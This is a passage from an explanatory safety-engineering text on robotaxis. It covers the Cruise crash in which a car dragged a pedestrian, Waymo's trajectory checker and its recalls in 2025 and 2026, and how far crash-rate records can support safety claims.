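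There is usually time to correct such an error on a slow column, whereas the braking car in the first example has only 2.8 seconds. Operators who used to move the valves every 15 minutes can take over from a controller that performs badly, and if that fails, the plant can shut down.

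## The Cruise robotaxi that moved after a crash

If a plant's learned controller performs badly, the plant can shut down and wait for an engineer. A driverless car can also stop, but it is then standing in traffic, and its software has to determine whether to stay there. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over with her underneath it.

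Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published the two reports together but redacted much of Exponent's. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) drew different conclusions from the same reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

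### The crash second by second

The empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. Both set off when the light turned green, and a pedestrian then began to cross the far side of the intersection against her signal. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 9 km/h |
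| −5.3 s | She crosses into the Nissan's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 s | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is 6.55 m from the point of impact | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her | 30 km/h |
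| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 km/h |
| 1.83 s | It begins to pull over, dragging her | up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 m (20 feet) further on | 0 km/h |

The software had tracked the pedestrian for half a minute before she stepped into the road. A deep-learning model correctly predicted that she would have left the car's lane by the time the car arrived, so the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Slowing down is useful even when the prediction is right, because it gives the car more time to react if something else goes wrong. From about 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked both paths for conflicts with the car's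 own route, but did not check whether they conflicted with each other.

Exponent calculated that the car could have narrowly avoided her if it had commanded braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It commanded braking half a second later. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently, and it braked because it detected an unidentified object ahead. If the car had been traveling at 18 km/h when she landed 6.55 m away, it could have braked after the same delay and still stopped about 1.5 m short of her.

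Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. At that moment the Cruise car was about 23 m from the eventual point of impact, and it needed less than 7 m to stop. Even with the same half-second delay, it would have had more than 10 m to spare. The conclusion is more convincing for a human driver. According to Exponent, a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping would then have taken about another second.

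### The two errors behind the pull-over

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", which the engineering society SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal.

Cruise's software could reach this condition in several ways. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the software chose between pulling over and staying put after a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software treated any object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a possible person, so its failure to identify the pedestrian made no difference at this stage. The location of the impact did make a difference, because after a frontal impact the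 car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side impact, the software chose an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car out of traffic.

The software located the impact using tracking data from just before it. The pedestrian was so low and close that the laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

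The second error was in the map. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. But the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to what the software had inferred, since a car that has brushed against something at its side and is blocking a lane might cause a second crash if it stays. But pulling over is about the worst thing the car can do with a person underneath, so the choice depends on how confidently the software can rule that out. Suppose that waiting in the lane for a minute has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and that moving with someone underneath always causes one. Moving is then safer only if the chance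 that someone is underneath is less than one in 100,000. The software cannot justify an estimate anywhere near that low when the car has just hit a possible person and the software has lost track of her.

The dragging ended when the software stopped the car as it would for a mechanical fault. Her body had resisted the car's motion, and a monitor found that one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others'. Koopman writes that the pull-over might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m. The software never recognised her, although a side camera had her lower legs in view the whole time. It detected them only briefly and did not classify them.

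### Why a car has no single safe state

A reactor usually has one known safe state, and its engineers work out in advance how to reach it. The imaginary reactor reaches it through emergency cooling, which leaves the reactor cool even if the alarm was false.

Cruise's cars had trouble choosing whether to stop in their lane, drive on or pull over. In 2022, one car predicted a collision with a speeding vehicle in a right-turn lane and stopped to let it pass. The AI Incident Database's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) links the resulting recall to a collision that injured several people. Cruise maintained that the car had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to cause a serious collision. In August 2023, another car drove through a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. The car in the October crash made the mistake of pulling over.

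Stopping in a lane also obstructs other people, including ambulance crews. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a San Francisco agency's complaint that unplanned stops by driverless cars lasted from minutes to hours. Under the April 2026 rules, manufacturers must explain how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition, and how they stop in a controlled way if they can't reach one. Manufacturers must also report vehicles stuck in traffic lanes and say whether any stopped on railway tracks, where it is unsafe to stay put.

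The Cruise car's fallback also lacked the independence that process engineers require of a trip. The tracking software that had trouble following the pedestrian before the impact also wrongly determined where the impact was. The imaginary reactor had the same weakness when its controller and trip shared a thermometer. A collision is evidence that the car's picture of its surroundings may be wrong, so it is risky to act on that picture alone right afterward.

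### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe machine goes to its safe state when a part fails. In many plants, air pressure holds a shut-off valve open against a spring, so the spring closes the valve if the air supply fails. This design works only where the safe state requires no further control.

A fail-operational machine can keep working after a fault for at least long enough to reach a safe state. Driverless cars need this because even stopping requires control. A car braking from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds to stop and has to steer along its lane the whole time. If its only steering computer fails on a bend, switching everything off will send it off the road.

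In a car with a driver-assistance system, the driver is the backup. At higher levels of automation, nobody may be ready to take over, so the car needs its own backup for every function that a controlled stop requires. Engineers typically provide two independently powered ways to brake, a steering motor that still works after losing half its windings, and a backup computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. As with two shut-off valves in series, the benefit depends on the redundant parts not failing from the same cause.

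Cruise's software graded malfunctions by how well the car could still drive. A car with a minor fault finished its shift. A car with a more serious fault could complete its trip under stricter limits and return for repair, or pull over. If the car lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system would slow it gradually and steer it away from places such as intersections. If it lost the main system completely, it would stop quickly in its lane.

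Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the dragging, so redundancy of this kind would not have prevented it. A backup computer running the same program on the same data would also have recorded a side impact. Safety engineers call this a performance insufficiency, meaning the hazard arises although nothing is broken.

### Koopman's case for waiting

Koopman and Exponent agree that the software's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian would return to the robotaxi's lane contributed to the crash. They also agree that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

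Exponent and Koopman differ on what went wrong afterwards. Exponent says the root cause of the movement was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. Koopman objects to the design itself, because the software would also have moved the car after a real side impact that might have involved a person. He thinks a car that may have hit someone should stay put until a remote assistant has checked. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car had already been moving for about three seconds.

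The published reports give no reason for the immediate pull-over beyond the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have been responding to criticism of its cars for blocking traffic. If so, frequent and visible traffic blockages influenced the design more than the risk of a rare but much worse outcome.

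Koopman's recommendation seems right for an ordinary city street, where a short wait does little harm. It needs exceptions, since a car on a railway crossing may have to move at once, and the remote connection may fail. The assistant also needs a view of the area around and under the car. In this case, the side camera would have been enough. California's new reporting rules do not discourage such a wait, because they count a vehicle as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

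Quinn Emanuel and Koopman also disagree about blame. Quinn Emanuel writes that the crash would never have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled the scene. Koopman accepts this as narrowly true, but argues that a driverless car must respond reasonably to dangers that others create. He also criticises Exponent for judging the car inconsistently, sometimes as a machine with fast reactions and sometimes as a human driver who could not have braked in time. He thinks Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early, since a person on board could have prevented the dragging.

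### Suspension, disclosure and recall

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending the commercial permit: the vehicles were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the order, Cruise showed officials a video the day after the crash, but the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again.

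Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection. It criticised the company for not describing the dragging in words, although more than 100 employees knew of it before the meeting. It did not find that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. In September 2024, under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over two written crash reports that omitted the dragging. Two months later it accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. This admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, at least for the written reports.

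The recall covered the software on 950 cars. Cruise said the car would have stayed where it was after the impact if it had had the update. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

The update changed how the software responds to a collision but did not address the acceleration towards the crosswalk or the late braking. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and notes that the car took avoiding action each time. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations, without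 ruling on whether the cars had been cautious enough.

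## Waymo's trajectory checker and its recalls

In the Cruise crash, the car started moving again partly because its driving system had misjudged where the impact occurred. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, uses a second component that, like a safety filter, checks each movement the driving software proposes and can reject it. Even so, Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, after its cars had passed stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes, driven into floodwater and started moving against a police officer's signal.

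### How the software proposes and checks a trajectory

A trajectory is a planned path with a speed for each point along it. Waymo's cars get theirs from a neural network that the company calls a foundation model. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, one part of this network combines camera, radar and laser scanner readings quickly enough for fast reactions, and produces a list of objects and learned numerical descriptions. A second part, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets images with the help of knowledge learned from text. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but a lane past it is free, the first part finds room to drive through, while the second can signal that it would be better to turn around. A third part uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate trajectories.

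Waymo trains its learned controller partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where another network scores the driving. The networks in the car are smaller versions that learned from models too large to run there.

The list of objects and the road layout matter for safety because a separate program can use them to check a trajectory. It can calculate whether the trajectory would hit something, need more grip than the tyres have, or cross a red light. A checker that received only a command such as "brake at 2 m/s²" could do little, because whether the command is safe depends on what is ahead.

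Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes this checker as an independent validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" but also "AI-based", and says it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. That makes it quite different from a plant's trip, which compares a thermometer reading with a threshold. If the checker is itself learned, "hard" means that it can reject a trajectory, not that it judges trajectories reliably. Neither post gives a proof or a failure rate for the checker.

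The checker also seems to rely at least partly on the network it is checking, which limits its independence. According to the earlier post, the foundation model produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. It is unclear from the posts whether the checker has any perception of its own.

### The argument about end-to-end driving

A pure end-to-end system is a single network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He argued that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no reload button. Waymo also objects that nobody can easily tell how such a network reached a decision. When a network has separate parts, engineers can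 test each one, for instance by checking whether the first part found every object in a scene.

Tesla also used to build its software from separate modules, which it found easier to debug. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company gave them up because "codifying human values was really difficult". Someone who writes driving rules has to decide, for example, how long a car should wait behind a parked van before crossing the centre line, whereas a network can learn such judgements from many examples of human driving. Wayve, a British company, argues that a single network also adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies expect simple designs to outperform more complex ones as data and computing power grow.

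Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes a good case that the two camps exaggerate their differences. Waymo trains its network end to end, so errors in the final trajectory are also used to correct the parts that perceive the scene. Wayve's own diagram of its single network includes a "safety expert sub-system". The two camps still disagree mainly about whether the network should produce outputs that people can inspect, and whether something else should check its plans.

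### Five recalls in a year

In the United States, a manufacturer recalls vehicles by reporting a safety defect and a remedy to NHTSA. If the remedy is a software update, the cars don't have to return to a garage. Waymo owns all the recalled cars, and most of its recalls covered nearly its whole driverless fleet at the time. The filings contain Waymo's own account of what went wrong.

| Recall and filing date | What the cars should have done | Events given | Vehicles | Remedy |
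|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, 10 December 2025 | Stay still for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm out | 12 citations | 3,067 | Software update, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026, 6 May 2026 | Stay out of floodwater too deep to cross | 1 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| 26E035, 17 June 2026 | Stay out of freeway construction zones | 13 | 3,871 | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
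| 26E086, 19 November 2026 | Stay out of closed freeway lanes | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a software remedy to follow |
| 26E087, 19 November 2026 | Stay stopped when an officer has signalled to stop | 1 collision | 4,488 | Software update, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

### A school bus recognised and then passed

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end.

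Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses but then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the aim of stopping for school buses conflicted with another aim of the software, which was to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking that bus or another such vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

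Both aims are sensible, and cars had driven with the second one before without this result. The problem began when a change elsewhere in the software brought the two into conflict. Penalties in reinforcement learning have a similar weakness, because enough reward for something else can outweigh a violation. A true constraint would have prevented this by ruling out driving past a bus's stop arm, even to avoid holding up the bus. The remedy gave obeying the stop arm priority over not holding up the bus.

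This case gives some support to each side of the end-to-end argument. Elluswamy could point out that this kind of conflict arises when people write down aims one by one. Waymo could reply that its engineers identified the behaviour in October, within weeks of the first known event on 22 September, which would probably have been harder with a single network.

The violations continued after the update reached the last car on 17 November. Austin's school district recorded more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. By then the district had counted 24 since the start of the school year. In early December it had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to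 Illegally Pass School Buses*, that some cars had not stopped for a bus at all, which the stated cause does not explain.

The violation on 12 January had yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended waiting for a person to check, and this is still a reasonable design. But it makes the assistant a layer of protection, and process engineers assume that an operator fails to respond correctly about one time in 10, even in a well-designed system.

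Five human drivers passed the same bus. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, have had no collisions in these events, and outperform human drivers around school buses. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for the offence, so Waymo's share was tiny. A police official there replied that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since a fleet covers far more ground than one driver, but all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so an error that an update fails to fix remains in every car.

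On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, so the update did not end the violations. It may still have made them less frequent. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the two months before an update and 15 in the year after it, 60% would come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the actual rates can't be calculated from the public document because NHTSA has kept the totals confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

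The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance, but Waymo refused. Those hours include both rush hours, so agreeing would have been expensive. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop driving once its software is proven to be breaking a traffic rule, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo restricted its service much more quickly over floodwater.

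### Keeping cars away from water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. On faster roads, Waymo's software could slow for such water without stopping.

That same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at places and times with a higher risk of flooding. Narrowing the domain is often the best immediate step because it requires no new ability from the software, though someone must predict where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from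 freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first limits therefore probably covered too little. NHTSA accepted them only as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report with a final remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

Waymo also tried restrictions on freeways, with worse results. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars learn of and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among the signs and lights and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway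 construction zones*).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the software recognises the zone but gives priority to avoiding another hazard, as might happen if a lorry drifts towards the car and the only open space is behind the cones. Swerving there may even be right for a second or two if the lorry would otherwise hit the car, but continuing at speed among workers is not.

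Waymo again restricted freeway driving, then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were making a "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody passes them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing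 With Human Instructions*). The empty road ahead of the patrol cars looks open, so a driver has to infer from the weaving that it is closed.

Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California's DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective action taken after the May incidents. A restriction that still allows freeway driving depends on knowing which lanes are closed and telling every car in time. Crews move cones during a shift and police can close a road within seconds, so a list of planned closures will always miss some.

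The counts alone don't measure how much the June update helped, because Waymo was also expanding. It enlarged its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Still, its cars were entering closed lanes again within about three months of returning to the freeway.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to the public because they kept entering zones where people were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its fixes work, including for emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept serving surface streets. It said that it was working with the DMV and that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to the Reuters report *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic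 control* in The Straits Times.

### An officer hidden by passing traffic

A car can break a rule without hitting anything because collision avoidance does not depend on the rule. When a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus in 2025, it turned right to avoid the bus's front corner and then passed close to children getting off, according to the document NHTSA issued to open its investigation. Waymo said in its school-bus filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as cars passed buses.

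This protection is real but covers only what the sensors can detect in time. Many traffic rules exist for dangers the sensors cannot detect. A school bus's stop arm warns that a child may step out from behind the bus, and an officer in an intersection may see a vehicle that a waiting driver cannot.

The hand-signal recall followed a collision of this kind. The car-news site AutoSpies gives the fullest account in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and Reuters confirms the main point. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped as instructed. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

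The car had recognised and obeyed the rule, but it stopped applying it when the officer disappeared from view. In control terms, the state was incomplete, because it has to include an instruction given five seconds ago. A plant's trip has this memory built in, since it normally stays in force until someone resets it. A car could similarly hold "stop" until it sees a signal to go.

The car may never receive that signal. The officer might leave, or wave through a whole line of cars while hidden behind a van. A car that waited indefinitely would block the intersection, so it needs a second way to end the wait, such as a remote assistant or evidence that normal traffic has resumed. Either can be wrong, as the assistant's answer in Austin was.

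Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, less than two weeks before it filed the recall, which is too short a time to judge the remedy. In its August post, Waymo had named reading officers' hand signals as a task for its vision-language model, but noted that such models are too slow for real-time control.

### What a checker can enforce

The school-bus, flood and work-zone filings do not mention the validation layer, so it is unclear whether it lacked the relevant rule, accepted the same mistaken conclusion as the rest of the software, or had some other problem. But even a validation layer that made no errors of its own would have approved some of these cars' trajectories.

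A minimum distance applies all the time, so a checker only has to measure the gap. The school-bus rule applies under a condition. Let A mean that a bus is stopped here with its signals on. The law requires

if A, then speed = 0

but the checker has no direct access to A. It has only an estimate Â, based on sensors and learned models, and so it enforces

if Â, then speed = 0

When A is true and Â is false, driving past the bus satisfies the second rule. The trajectory is smooth, hits nothing and stays below the speed limit, so the checker has no basis for rejecting it.

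Suppose a fleet encounters 3,000 stopped school buses a week, and its perception system misses the signals of one in 1,000. Suppose also that the planner proposes to drive past 1% of the buses whose signals are recognised, because it gives another aim more weight. Without a checker, there would be about 33 violations a week, 30 from bad trade-offs and three from missed signals. A perfect checker that uses the same perception system would prevent only the 30 from bad trade-offs. Making the checker stricter about the rule would not prevent the other three.

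Giving the checker its own perception would reduce these violations. If a second detector misses one signal in 100, independently of the first, the three violations a week fall to 0.03, or about one every eight months. The benefit shrinks if both detectors can fail for the same reason, as with the two shut-off valves. If a tenth of the missed signals are invisible to both, perhaps because a lorry is in the way, the fleet still commits about one violation every three weeks.

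The other option is to act on suspicion. Let p be the probability that the rule applies, H the harm from breaking it and S the harm from stopping when it does not apply. Stopping is then better if

p·H > (1 − p)·S, or p > S/(S + H)

On a quiet street, stopping needlessly for a bus delays the car by a few seconds. If passing a bus with its signals on is 10,000 times worse than that delay, the car should stay stopped whenever the chance that the signals are on exceeds about 0.01%. By this estimate, the Austin car was right to stop and ask, but a single answer from someone watching by video could hardly have lowered the chance to 0.01%.

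Stopping on a freeway is itself dangerous. If a needless stop in a live lane is a tenth as harmful as entering a closed lane, the car should stop only when the chance of a closure exceeds about 9%, so it will sometimes enter a closed lane despite some evidence of the closure. Slowing down is less harmful than stopping, so it makes sense at a lower probability. The June update added slowing for cars that might already be in a construction zone, which makes entering one less dangerous but does not prevent it.

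## What an operating record can prove

In the year that Waymo filed its five recalls, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This record is good evidence for some claims about a learned controller and very weak evidence for others, depending mainly on how rare the relevant event is.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes on those miles, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

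| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Most of these counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals as graphs. The intervals here come from an exact Poisson calculation on the counts and assume the benchmark has no error. The last interval is wide because it is based on only three crashes, but even its pessimistic end is an 85% reduction.

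The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 169, and these made up almost half of their injury crashes. A car can avoid running into the vehicle ahead, but it has much less control over whether someone runs into it from behind.

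Two earlier peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers used the same approach. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and at 56.7 million miles they again found the largest reduction at intersections.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The record therefore provides no evidence of safety around closed freeway lanes, which were involved in two of the recalls.

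The human crash rate used for comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate is based on the miles its own vehicles drive, so the human rate has to be calculated per vehicle too. Nationally, counting vehicles raises the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

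Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, because people crash more often in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67, 0.86 and 0.56. The reported reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mostly because the human rates differ.

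Finally, Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark does not account for the time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages. It also covers hardly any driving in snow.

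### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the federal crash reports, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

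By city, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the Austin sample was small. IIHS counts minor crashes as well as injuries, which probably explains part of the difference from Waymo's figure of a 90% reduction in San Francisco. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily.

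*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the total. The paper finds that the mix agrees with Waymo's published reductions. This is a useful check on the pattern of reductions across crash types, but it cannot confirm the overall crash rate.

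Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo's new cars, with their expensive sensors, are being compared with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking. But by Waymo's figures, such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent only about one crash in eight. Insurance claims also weaken the objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

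Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard than the average driver, but their crash rate is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver in its simulations but not in its crash-rate comparisons.

Philip Koopman, also in Infobae, argues that aggregate dashboards work as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's selection rules partly support him. The comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed to it. This is reasonable because police records don't count untouched vehicles either, but it means that a robotaxi could cause a crash between two other cars without affecting its score.

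### The rule of three

For events that have not happened at all, there is a simple calculation. If an event occurs at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−λn)

If the rate λ were 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be e^(−3), or about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower, though the record cannot show that it is.

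*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which makes the required distance 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles.

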